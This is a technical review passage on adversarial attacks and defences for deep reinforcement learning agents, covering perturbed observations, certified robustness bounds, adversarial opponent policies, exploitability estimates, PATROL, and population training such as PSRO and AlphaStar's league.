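Most of the results in the last two sections come from attacking a trained agent and recording its return. If the attack misses the worst case, the agent looks safer than it is. A certificate avoids this problem by proving a limit on the damage any allowed attack can do, but existing proofs hold only under narrow conditions.

### One agent under five attacks

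The table shows how much the choice of attack matters for one agent trained with SA-PPO, which is PPO with a smoothness penalty. It gives the agent's average return on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, with the standard deviation over 50 episodes. Every attack could change each entry of the observation by up to $\varepsilon=0.05$. Zhang and colleagues reported all the results except the last, which Sun and colleagues added.

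| Attack | How it picks the false observation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 4,487 ± 61 |
| Random noise | By chance | 4,867 ± 39 |
| Robust Sarsa | Makes this step's action look worst to a value function | 3,808 ± 138 |
| Maximal action difference | Changes this step's action as much as possible | 3,668 ± 1,789 |
| Learned adversary | Plans ahead and sets every entry itself | 2,908 ± 1,136 |
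| PA-AD | A director plans ahead and an actor finds the observation | 1,042 ± 153 |

Random noise raised the agent's return by 8 per cent, which is possible because the policy was not optimal. A tester who tried only random noise would therefore conclude that the agent was fully robust. The one-step attacks cut the return by 15 to 18 per cent, the learned adversary by 35 per cent and PA-AD by 77 per cent, and a stronger attack might cut it further.

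The choice of attack can also change which of two agents looks better. Sun and colleagues compared SA-PPO with ATLA, which trains against a learned adversary. On Walker2d, SA-PPO had the higher return under random noise and Robust Sarsa, but ATLA had the higher return under the learned adversary (3,663 versus 2,908) and PA-AD (1,224 versus 1,042). Averaged over all five attacks, SA-PPO's return was slightly higher (3,259 versus 3,178). The lowest return is the better measure because the average includes weak attacks that a capable attacker would not use.

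Even the lowest return found depends on how well the tester searched for attacks. On Pong, with a budget of 0.0002, an ordinary DQN agent scored 20 out of 21 against an adversary that learned to set every pixel, while a simple one-step attack brought the score down to −10. No single attack is strongest in every case, so Zhang and colleagues tried hundreds of adversaries on each agent and reported the lowest return.

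### Training against one attacker and facing another

PA-ATLA replaces ATLA's learned adversary with PA-AD. Sun and colleagues tested agents trained with each method against both attackers, which shows how well protection against one attacker carries over to the other.

| Training and test attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA, learned adversary | 1,772 | 3,663 | 5,058 | 3,765 |
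| PA-ATLA, learned adversary | 1,529 | 3,450 | 4,872 | 3,694 |
| ATLA, PA-AD | 1,232 | 1,224 | 2,576 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA, PA-AD | 2,521 | 2,248 | 3,840 | 2,986 |

Under the older learned adversary, PA-ATLA earned 86 to 98 per cent of ATLA's return, although it had never trained against that adversary. Under PA-AD, ATLA earned only 7 to 67 per cent of PA-ATLA's return. Training against PA-AD therefore protected agents from the older adversary much better than training against the older adversary protected them from PA-AD. However, both attackers work within the same budget, so these results provide little evidence about other changes to the observation.

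### Weaknesses outside the budget

Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether one fixed pattern could mislead an agent for a whole game, or even in a different game. The experiment had three steps:

1. Pick a frame from a random episode and compute a small change that makes the agent choose a different action.
2. Scale this change to a Euclidean length at which random noise barely affects the score.
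3. Add the same pattern to every frame of another episode, which may be from another game or played by an agent trained with another algorithm.

Korkmaz measured the impact on a scale from 0 (no change in the score) to 1 (the score of an agent that always takes the worst action). On ordinary agents in six Atari games, the more effective of two ways to compute the pattern had an impact of 0.52 to 1.00 within the same game and 0.31 to 0.99 across games. The impact of random noise never exceeded 0.08.

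In the game JamesBond, a fixed pattern (0.61) did much more damage than a new perturbation for every frame (0.10). The fixed pattern kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles, while the per-frame perturbations caused a different mistake each time.

Korkmaz then added patterns computed on ordinary agents to the observations of SA-DQN agents, which had trained with a smoothness penalty:

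| Game played by SA-DQN | Random noise | Pattern from the same game | Pattern from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| BankHeist | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Korkmaz concludes that SA-DQN, like ordinary DQN, learns to use features of the games that help it choose actions but that small changes can easily alter.

The Pong result shows a weakness outside the attack budget that SA-DQN trained for, so it does not contradict the perfect score that SA-DQN kept under attack in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Those tests limited the change to each pixel, while Korkmaz limited the total Euclidean length of the change. Changing all 7,056 pixels of an 84-by-84 image by one grey level has the same Euclidean length as changing 49 pixels by 12 levels, so a pattern concentrated in a few pixels can stay within Korkmaz's limit and still far exceed SA-DQN's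 per-pixel budget.

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz tested image changes that require no knowledge of the agent: altered brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, a shift of a pixel or two, a rotation of a few degrees and a slight change of perspective. These lowered ordinary agents' performance about as much as an optimised attack did. For example, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997 on BankHeist.

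The evidence is mixed for the paper's stronger claim, that adversarial training makes agents more vulnerable to such changes. With settings fixed in advance, nearly every agent collapsed on BankHeist and Pong, whether it was trained ordinarily or with SA-DQN or RADIAL. The clearest exception favoured the defence, with blur having an impact of 0.98 on the ordinary BankHeist agent and 0.003 on the SA-DQN agent. The claim rests on further tests in which Korkmaz varied the strength of each change. In one, adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel had almost no effect on the ordinary agent but made the adversarially trained one fail completely.

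Even if the defences never covered such changes, they seem to have made agents worse at something they could already do, because ordinary agents tolerated an increase of 3.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as the settings suggest, even that increase is three times the usual training budget of one grey level.

Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training protects agents against fine-grained changes but makes them more vulnerable to broad ones. An analysis of spatial frequencies shows that optimised attacks mainly add fine detail, while changes in brightness and geometry affect coarser structure. This fits the explanation, but it does not show that training against fine detail causes the vulnerability to broad changes.

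*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that current defences look effective because attacks with a limit on pixel changes can hardly alter what an image means. Its attack, SHIFT, drops this limit and uses a diffusion model to produce realistic images of a different state that also fit the preceding frames. It broke the existing defences, including the most sophisticated ones. A smooth policy offers little protection, because the false image may show a state that calls for a different action.

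### A guarantee for one decision

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a guarantee to a DQN agent that has already finished training. Their method, CARRL, changes only how the agent chooses its actions:

1. Treat every state within $\varepsilon$ of the observation as possibly the true one.
2. For each action, compute a lower bound on the network's Q-value over all these states.
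3. Take the action with the highest lower bound.

The second step is a form of network verification, which proves limits on a network's outputs. Like SA-PPO's convex relaxation, it follows ranges of inputs through the network. If a neuron computes $\max(0,z)$ and $z$ can be positive or negative, CARRL bounds the output between two parallel lines. For example, if $z$ is between −1 and 3, the output lies between $0.75z$ and $0.75(z+1)$.

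With these lines in place of the neurons, the lower bound becomes a linear function of the state, $w\cdot s+b$. Its minimum over all states near the observation $\hat s$ is then

$$\underline Q(\hat s,a)=w\cdot\hat s+b-\sum_i\varepsilon_i|w_i|$$

when each entry $i$ can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon_i$. The limits can differ, so a designer can allow for errors in a pedestrian's measured position but none in the location of the robot's own goal.

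Suppose the value of turning left could be from 2 to 11 and the value of braking from 7 to 9. An ordinary agent might turn left, while CARRL brakes. Whatever the true state is, the best action is worth at most 11 and braking is worth at least 7, so braking is worth at most 4 less than the best action. This bound is CARRL's certificate, and it assumes that the network has learned the correct values, which verification cannot check.

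The bounds become loose as $\varepsilon$ grows. Everett and colleagues simulated a task where a vehicle earned a reward of 1 for reaching its goal without hitting a pedestrian. For one action, the lowest value they found by sampling was 0.3, but the guaranteed bound was 0.16. Under attack, a moderate $\varepsilon$ reduced collisions and raised the reward. The reward fell sharply when $\varepsilon$ was above about 0.2, and at 2.0 the vehicle drove away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal.

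On cart-pole, a one-step attack cut the ordinary agent's return from 200 to 105, and CARRL restored it to 200. But the attack was designed to mislead the ordinary agent's way of choosing actions, so this wasn't an adaptive test. CARRL's certificate doesn't depend on the attack.

Computing the bounds raised the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds on cart-pole and from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds in the pedestrian task. These networks were tiny, with two layers of 4 neurons for cart-pole and two layers of 64 for the pedestrian task, and the time grows in proportion to the size of the network. For $\varepsilon$ below 0.1, a slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action more than 99 per cent of the time.

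### From one decision to a whole episode

If the network's values are correct and each action is worth at most $c$ less than the best one, the losses can add up to as much as $c/(1-\gamma)$ over an episode. In the braking example, with $c=4$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is 400, far more than the 11 the agent could have earned.

Unbounded sensor noise causes a similar problem. Everett and colleagues suggest setting $\varepsilon$ to two standard deviations, which covers about 95 per cent of readings from a sensor with normally distributed errors. But the chance that 100 independent readings all stay within this range is about 1 per cent.

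Randomised smoothing, another way to obtain guarantees, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the observation before the agent acts. The agent's behaviour, averaged over the noise, then cannot change abruptly when the observation changes slightly. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* describes several methods based on this idea.

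One of them, CROP (2022), averages the Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation. If the averages are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the two best actions have averages $q_1$ and $q_2$, the choice stays the same for any perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.1$, $q_1=0.8$ and $q_2=0.6$, this radius is about 0.029. Spread evenly over an 84-by-84 image, it amounts to less than a tenth of a grey level per pixel. Every decision also takes as many network evaluations as there are noisy copies.

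Certifying a radius for each step does not certify the return of the episode. Wherever the radius is smaller than the budget, an attack may change the action and lead the agent into states that the tester never examined. The adversary can also observe the noise from earlier steps and adjust its next perturbation, so later observations depend on earlier attacks. Sampling errors also accumulate. If each estimated radius is correct with 99.9 per cent confidence, there may be no guarantee that 1,000 of them are all correct.

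CROP can bound the whole return by following every action that an attack could cause and recording the lowest return it finds. This gives a tighter bound than sampling noisy episodes, but the search can become very large. If an attack can cause either of two actions at each of 20 steps, the search has to cover more than a million paths.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi avoided this search by giving the adversary a single budget $B$ for the total Euclidean length of all its perturbations in an episode. The adversary may divide the budget between steps as it goes along. They proved that, for the purpose of the bound, it is enough to consider an adversary that spends the whole budget on one entry of the first observation. The problem then reduces to comparing two normal distributions with centres $B$ apart. If the smoothed agent reaches a certain return with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, it still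 does so under attack with probability at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

For $p=0.95$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the guaranteed probability is 87 per cent at $B=0.1$, 74 per cent at $B=0.2$ and 36 per cent at $B=0.4$.

These budgets are small compared with those in ordinary attack tests. An adversary that can change each of four sensor readings by 0.05 in each of 200 steps can produce a total length of 1.41, for which the guaranteed probability is less than one in ten million. More noise improves the guarantee for a given $p$, but it also makes observations less accurate, which can lower $p$. The method adds almost nothing to the time per decision, because the agent draws one noise sample and evaluates the network once. The main work is running enough noisy episodes beforehand to estimate $p$.

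ReCePS (2024) bounds the expected return directly, without first choosing a target return, and can also handle other measures of length. *Certifying Lower Bounds* (2026) extends it to risk-averse agents by bounding the exponential utility

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta G}\right]$$

where $G$ is the return and a negative $\beta$ gives more weight to bad outcomes. Suppose one policy earns 100 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 80. The first has the higher average, but at $\beta=-0.05$ its utility is only about 45, compared with 80 for the second.

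In experiments on standard control tasks and a machine replacement problem, agents trained to be risk-averse generally had higher certified bounds than risk-neutral ones, especially for larger budgets. This held even when the bound was on the ordinary average return. Beyond a certain point, more risk aversion made the agents overcautious and lowered the bounds. The certificate applies to attacks with a limited total perturbation per episode, so its values are not directly comparable with returns under attacks whose budget resets at every step.

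### Other kinds of disturbance

All of these certificates concern false observations. Everett and colleagues also tested CARRL with correct observations, against a pedestrian who deliberately tried to collide with the vehicle. CARRL still allowed for an error in the pedestrian's position, which made the vehicle keep a larger distance and reduced collisions. The defence helped here because keeping a larger distance is useful in both cases, although the gain in reward was smaller than under false observations.

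Training against one kind of disturbance can help or hurt an agent's performance under another. Training against pushes helped RARL's robots cope with changed physics, but it made most of Ma and colleagues' driving agents perform worse when the vehicle changed. Benchmarks such as Robust Gymnasium (2025) and the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite test several kinds of disturbance together, so a defence that only matches a single attack is less likely to score well.

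### Return lost when nobody attacks

Natural return, measured without an attack, also varies widely between defences. The table compares three methods with ordinary PPO, using results from Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues. ATLA again includes memory and the smoothness penalty.

| Task | $\varepsilon$ in the attack tests | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
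| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | +17% | +4% | +9% |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 0% | −14% | −7% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | −49% | −13% | −12% |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | −25% | −6% | −4% |

SA-PPO lost natural return only on HalfCheetah and Ant, the tasks with the largest budget, but four tasks are too few to show that the budget was the reason. PA-ATLA was more robust on these two tasks and lost much less natural return, so protecting an agent on them does not require losses as large as SA-PPO's.

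Whether a defence is worth the loss of return in attack-free episodes depends on how often attacks occur. On HalfCheetah, the strongest attacks in these tests reduced the return to −660 for ordinary PPO, 2,512 for SA-PPO and 3,840 for PA-ATLA. If every episode has either no attack or the strongest one, SA-PPO has a higher average return than ordinary PPO only when more than about 52 per cent of episodes are attacked, and PA-ATLA only when more than about 16 per cent are. A designer who cares more about avoiding a fall than about average speed would accept the loss at a lower rate of attack.

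## Opponents trained to make an agent fail, and retraining against them

An adversarial policy controls an opponent that obeys the rules of the environment, and it learns to make one particular agent fail while that agent's own policy stays fixed. This restriction to legal actions is realistic because few attackers can rewrite an agent's sensor readings. For example, another driver can swerve in front of a self-driving car's cameras but cannot remove a building from the image.

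Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced this attack in *Adversarial Policies*. Their attacker can play against the victim any number of times but has no access to its network's weights. The victim's policy stays fixed, which they argue is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a policy and then stop changing it.

### Humanoids that win without standing up

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play, against random older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. Three of the contests involve humanoids:

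- In You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to reach a finish line, and the blocker wins if it doesn't.
- Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper.
- In Sumo Humans, a robot wins if it is still standing after its opponent has fallen.

The adversary trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training. Its only reward came at the end of each contest, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

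In the game You Shall Not Pass, an ordinary blocker from the self-play training won 47 per cent of games. The best of five adversaries won 86 per cent. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. A limp blocker and one that moved at random each won less than 1 per cent, so unfamiliar behaviour alone did not have this effect.

The adversaries in Kick and Defend didn't stand up either. In Sumo Humans, where a fall loses the game, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents won.

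Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary won through what the victim, a runner, saw of it. They masked the runner's view by replacing its readings of the blocker's position with fixed values from a typical starting position. This hurt the runner against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47 to 78 per cent. Against the adversary, however, the masked runner won 99 per cent of games. An ideal reasoner never does worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. The trained runner, however, had learned to rely on its view of the opponent, and the adversary exploited that.

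The victims' networks also had unusual internal activations when playing the adversary. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a network's activations during games against an ordinary opponent, then measured how probable its activations were against other opponents. Activations were least probable against the adversary, but only slightly more probable against an opponent that moved randomly, which rarely beat most of the victims. Unusual activations alone therefore do not explain the defeats.

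The attack worked much less well in Sumo Ants, where the robots have four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of their observation. The opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers in that observation for a humanoid and 15 for an ant. However, a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how much the adversary controls.

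### What a trained adversary can measure

The usual measure of an agent's weakness against opponents is its exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game, let $u(\nu,\pi)$ be the expected payoff of an adversary $\nu$ against the agent's policy $\pi$. Let $v$ be the value of the game, the payoff that the adversary's side would get if both sides played perfectly. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_\nu u(\nu,\pi)-v$$

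The policy that achieves the maximum is the best response. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. The best response is to always play paper, which wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25. An adversary that had only learned to play rock would win a quarter of the games and lose a quarter, so a tester who relied on it would find no weakness.

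A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on an agent's exploitability, because a stronger adversary may exist. For the same reason, the return measured under attack is only an upper bound on the agent's worst-case return.

A successful attack doesn't always measure how exploitable the victim is. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker's side raised its win rate by 39 percentage points, to 86 per cent, by changing only its own policy, so the runner and the ordinary blocker were not at an equilibrium. But the runner's exploitability remains unknown, because nobody knows the value of the game and blockers may have an advantage even against a perfect runner.

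Researchers have computed exploitability exactly for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points. Go has around $10^{170}$, far too many. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, therefore train an approximate best response:

1. Freeze the victim, and give the attacker a network that suggests moves and predicts the result.
2. Before each of the attacker's moves, search through possible continuations. Use the attacker's network to guide its own moves, and the victim's actual policy to choose the victim's.
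3. In games with hidden cards, sample the victim's possible cards according to how likely each is, given what the victim has done so far.
4. Train the network to predict the results of the games and the choices of the search, then repeat.

The second step is the main difference from a program such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, which predicts the opponent's moves in its search as if it were playing against itself. A search that queries the victim can find moves that would be bad against a good player but work against this one. This search also needs more access to the victim than Gleave and colleagues' attacker, which only plays games against it.

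Timbers and colleagues first tested the method where the exact answer was known. Against a limit hold'em player that acted at random, it found 90 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 65 per cent for an earlier method designed for poker. Its bound was therefore 10 per cent below the true value even for this very weak opponent.

Wang and colleagues also attacked a replica of AlphaZero that plays Go. They report that the attack won 90 per cent of games when the replica chose moves directly from its network, and 65 per cent when it examined 800 positions before each move (800 visits). They estimate that the replica with 800 visits was at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

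If the players take each colour equally often and no game is drawn, these win rates imply an exploitability of at least 0.8 and 0.3, on a scale where 1 means losing every game. The lower figure for the searching replica may mean that search removed weaknesses, or only that it made them harder for the attacker to find. Wang and colleagues later used a similar method against KataGo.

### Retraining on the adversary that won

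The simplest defence is to unfreeze the victim and continue training it against the adversary that beat it. Gleave and colleagues retrained one runner in You Shall Not Pass against only the adversary, and another against either the adversary or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random for each game.

Retraining cut the adversary's win rate against both runners to around 10 per cent. But the runner retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. The runner retrained against both opponents did better, though it still lost to the ordinary blocker in 57 per cent of games, roughly 10 percentage points more than before retraining.

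Gleave and colleagues then froze the two retrained runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. Unlike the first adversary, they won by lying flat on the ground so that the runner tripped over them. Gleave and colleagues see this as partial progress, because the new adversaries had to obstruct the runner physically instead of just confusing it. They suggest that more rounds of retraining, with a growing and varied pool of opponents, might protect against a wider range of attacks.

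Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, developed a stronger attack and found that retraining agents against it made them more resistant. Members of the same team later wrote, however, that such retraining protects agents only against the attack used in training.

Repeating the process does not necessarily help. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, show this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the victim is the first player and always shows heads:

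1. The adversary learns to show tails and wins every game.
2. The retrained victim shows tails and beats this adversary every time.
3. A new adversary shows heads and wins every game.
4. The victim retrains again and returns to heads, where it started.

In every round, the victim appears to succeed completely against the latest adversary, but its exploitability stays at its maximum of 1. The safe policy is to show each side half the time. Training against an equal mixture of both adversaries removes the reward for always showing one side, which is one reason to train against whole populations of opponents. But this mixture doesn't by itself teach the victim to randomise, because every policy does equally well against it.

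Guo and colleagues also ran ten rounds of retraining on one simple mathematical game and three larger ones, and the policies did not converge in any of them. The agents may still have become harder to beat, but without convergence there is no obvious point to stop retraining.

### PATROL and what its theorem proves

PATROL looks directly for an equilibrium, where no attacker can do better against either player than its existing opponent does. The algorithm trains $K$ pairs of policies:

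1. For each policy, find the strongest opponent among the $K$ policies on the other side.
2. Improve the policy against that opponent with PPO, and do this for both sides.
3. Update the estimate of the value function and repeat.
4. At the end, play all the policies against each other and keep the strongest one for each side.

If $V(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is the first player's expected return, the theorem states that the resulting pair $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$ satisfies

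$$V(\pi_1,\pi_2^*)-\delta\ \le\ V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)\ \le\ V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2)+\delta$$

for all policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Here $\delta$ is the error in the estimated value function, which shrinks as training collects more episodes. The right-hand inequality is the first player's protection, since no opponent can push its return more than $\delta$ below what it gets against $\pi_2^*$.

This provable defence guarantees a player only the value of the game, which may be a low win rate. In You Shall Not Pass, PATROL's first player won only 24 per cent of games against PATROL's second player. Even if the pair were an exact equilibrium, the first player would be guaranteed no more than that. The theorem also requires a smooth value function and a learning rate within certain limits, and Guo and colleagues note that it doesn't cover turn-based games such as Go.

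The proof also requires $K$ to be large enough that the strongest opponent in the population is a true best response. The main experiments used $K=2$, and the better of two partly trained policies is unlikely to be the best response among all possible policies. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not cover the agents that Guo and colleagues trained.

The proof also has a gap. It applies an inequality about one small update to the whole distance to the equilibrium in order to show that every update brings the policies closer to it. That distance can grow if the value function has several peaks, because a policy that starts near a low peak may climb it and move away from the highest one. The step would be valid if each player's return were a concave function of its own policy, which rules out separate peaks, but Guo and colleagues claim the theorem without this condition.

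The experimental evidence is better. In seven simple games with a known equilibrium, PATROL found it every time, while self-play and its variants often did not. Guo and colleagues then trained new adversaries against PATROL's agents in six larger games, including the four robot contests, Pong and StarCraft II. They used Gleave and colleagues' attack and a stronger one that also rewards the adversary for changing the victim's actions.

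Both attacks won less often against PATROL's agents than against agents from self-play, although the difference was unclear in Sumo Ants. The adversaries' average win rate never exceeded that of the opponent PATROL had trained alongside the victim. The adversaries also stopped behaving strangely. One would expect these results near an equilibrium, but a better attack might still find a weakness.

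Training for robustness didn't make PATROL's agents worse at ordinary play. In You Shall Not Pass, one of Bansal and colleagues' agents won 13 per cent of games against PATROL's second player and 28 per cent against a second player trained by self-play. The main drawback was training time, which rose from 24 to 41.5 hours for this game.

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) propose another provable defence in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*. They consider attackers who may have only partial control of the opponent, a case earlier models left out.

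### Attacks by a third party

An attacker can be a bystander rather than the victim's opponent. On a public road, for example, any other car can influence what a self-driving car does. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train bystanders to make a victim fail. The bystanders take no part in the victim's task and affect it only through the shared environment.

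This makes the adversary's reward harder to define, because a bystander may not know the victim's reward and may see only part of the scene. Peng and colleagues instead reward the adversary for two visible signs of failure, damage to the victim and delays to its task. A network with memory estimates this reward from the sequence of partial observations.

The attack cut the victims' win rate by 87 to 96 per cent on four StarCraft II maps. In a driving simulator, it cut the success rate by 80 per cent on a motorway and 40 per cent at an intersection. On some StarCraft II maps, the estimated reward worked much better than a conventional reward calculation. On one, it lowered the victims' win rate by an average of 80 per cent, compared with 20 per cent, and training took 2 million episodes instead of 18 million. On another, both methods lowered the win rate by 90 per cent. The attack worked better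 with more adversaries and when the victim's task was harder.

These figures don't show why the victims failed. A neutral car can confuse the victim, but it can also block the road, which would delay even a perfect driver. Hiding the neutral car from the victim, as Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker, would help to separate these two causes.

Peng and colleagues also report that, in a few experiments, existing defences did not stop the attack. PATROL's theorem does not apply here because it covers only two players with exactly opposed rewards. A policy that is safe against every move its opponent could make may never have encountered a third party.

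## Training against populations and leagues of opponents

Self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as retraining does in matching pennies. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors. An agent that always plays rock learns to play paper when it faces a copy of itself. Against a copy that plays paper, it learns scissors, and against scissors it learns rock again.

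Fictitious self-play breaks this loop by training against an equal mixture of all earlier versions. After rock and paper, for example, the agent faces each of them half the time, and its best reply is paper again. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium, which in rock-paper-scissors means playing each move a third of the time. Convergence can take many rounds, because the agent often adds another copy of a move it already has.

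### Choosing the mixture from a payoff table

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use game results to set the mixture. Each round of their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), uses a payoff table to compute a mixture for each player, such as a Nash equilibrium, and adds a new policy trained against the opponent's mixture. GRAD later used the same pattern against slowly changing perturbations.

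The table shows PSRO on rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock.

| Collection | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | Every move earns 0 | 0 |

Nobody can exploit the final mixture, so the process stops. PSRO normally starts from a policy that moves at random, which in this game would already be the solution.

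Exploitability stays at its maximum until the last policy is added, so stopping one round early would not have reduced it. Lanctot and colleagues note that in the worst case an algorithm of this kind has to list every strategy in the game, as it does here. That would be impractical in a large game, but they cite evidence that the equilibria of many games need fewer strategies.

An equilibrium mixture can also leave out opponents that beat the new policy. In the second round, the mixture consists only of paper, so the new policy, scissors, never trains against rock. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy in the collection a minimum probability of being the opponent.

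They tested whether this reduces overfitting in a game of laser tag, where players earn points by hitting each other with a beam. They paired agents from separate training runs, as Vinitsky and colleagues later did with disturbance adversaries. Agents that had simply learned side by side earned 34 per cent less combined reward with a partner from another run than with their training partner on one map, and 72 per cent less on another. Agents trained with a parallel version of PSRO earned 6 and 15 per cent less.

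In a small poker game, however, neural fictitious self-play eventually reached a lower exploitability than PSRO, though PSRO won more from weak opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that neural fictitious self-play became less exploitable because it averages its behaviour in each situation, while PSRO picks one whole policy at the start of a game.

Filling in the payoff table can take a lot of computation. With $K$ policies for each of $n$ players, the table has $K^n$ entries, so 100 policies for each of two players means 10,000 pairings, and every entry is an average over many games. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the largest share of the method's computation. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that the theoretical guarantees also fail outside two-player zero-sum games.

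### AlphaStar's league

The best-known use of a population is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Players choose one of three races, gather resources and build armies, and can see only part of what the opponent is doing. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained twelve agents at once in a league. All twelve started from networks that had learned to imitate human players, and they had three different roles:

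- The three main agents, one for each race, learn to beat everyone. They spend 35 per cent of their games on self-play and 50 per cent on all past players in the league. The remaining 15 per cent go to past main exploiters and to older main agents that they can no longer beat.
- The three main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents. If these are still too strong, an exploiter can practise on older copies of them first.
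- The six league exploiters train against all past players and look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

From time to time, the league stores a frozen copy of each agent as a new player. It copies an exploiter when the exploiter beats all its targets in more than 70 per cent of games, or after a time limit. As in GRAD, the older copies keep the main agents from forgetting how to beat earlier strategies.

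After adding a copy of itself to the league, a main exploiter resets to the imitation network, and a league exploiter does so with 25 per cent probability. The reset makes the exploiter more likely to find a different weakness next time. Main agents never reset. An exploiter's purpose is to expose a flaw, so it can use a trick that any prepared opponent would beat, but a main agent has to play well against everybody.

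Training lasted 44 days, with 32 of Google's specialised processors for each agent, and produced almost 900 players.

### How the league picks opponents

Fictitious self-play would waste many games on players that the agent already beats almost every time. The league instead chooses opponent $B$ for agent $A$ with probability proportional to

$$(1-x)^p$$

where $x$ is $A$'s chance of beating $B$. Suppose $p=2$ and an agent beats three opponents in 90, 50 and 10 per cent of games. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so the three opponents receive about 1, 23 and 76 per cent of the games. With equal shares, each would receive 33 per cent.

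A larger $p$ concentrates training on the hardest opponent, so the objective becomes closer to max-min. An agent that maximises its average win rate can ignore a rare strategy that always beats it. Under this rule, the agent faces that strategy more often until it learns to counter it.

If the agent rarely wins, though, it learns little from the games. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore use the weight $x(1-x)$, which is highest for an evenly matched opponent. In the example, this gives shares of 21, 58 and 21 per cent.

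### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a smaller experiment with one race and one map. The Elo rating measures strength against a fixed set of test agents. The last column gives the whole league's relative population performance, which they use to measure exploitability. A higher score is better.

| League | Elo rating of main agents | League score |
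|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

Under the usual Elo formula, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84 per cent of games against the weaker version. The much larger change in the league score suggests that the exploiters mainly improved robustness. But this score is based on comparing leagues with one another, so it covers only weaknesses that some agent in them had learned to exploit.

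A second experiment varied how the main agents chose their opponents. It also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture of past players | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half hardest past players | 1,540 | 71% |

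Self-play alone produced almost as strong an agent as the combination did, but that agent could no longer reliably beat all its earlier versions. An agent can therefore have a high strength rating despite the cycling that makes it exploitable.

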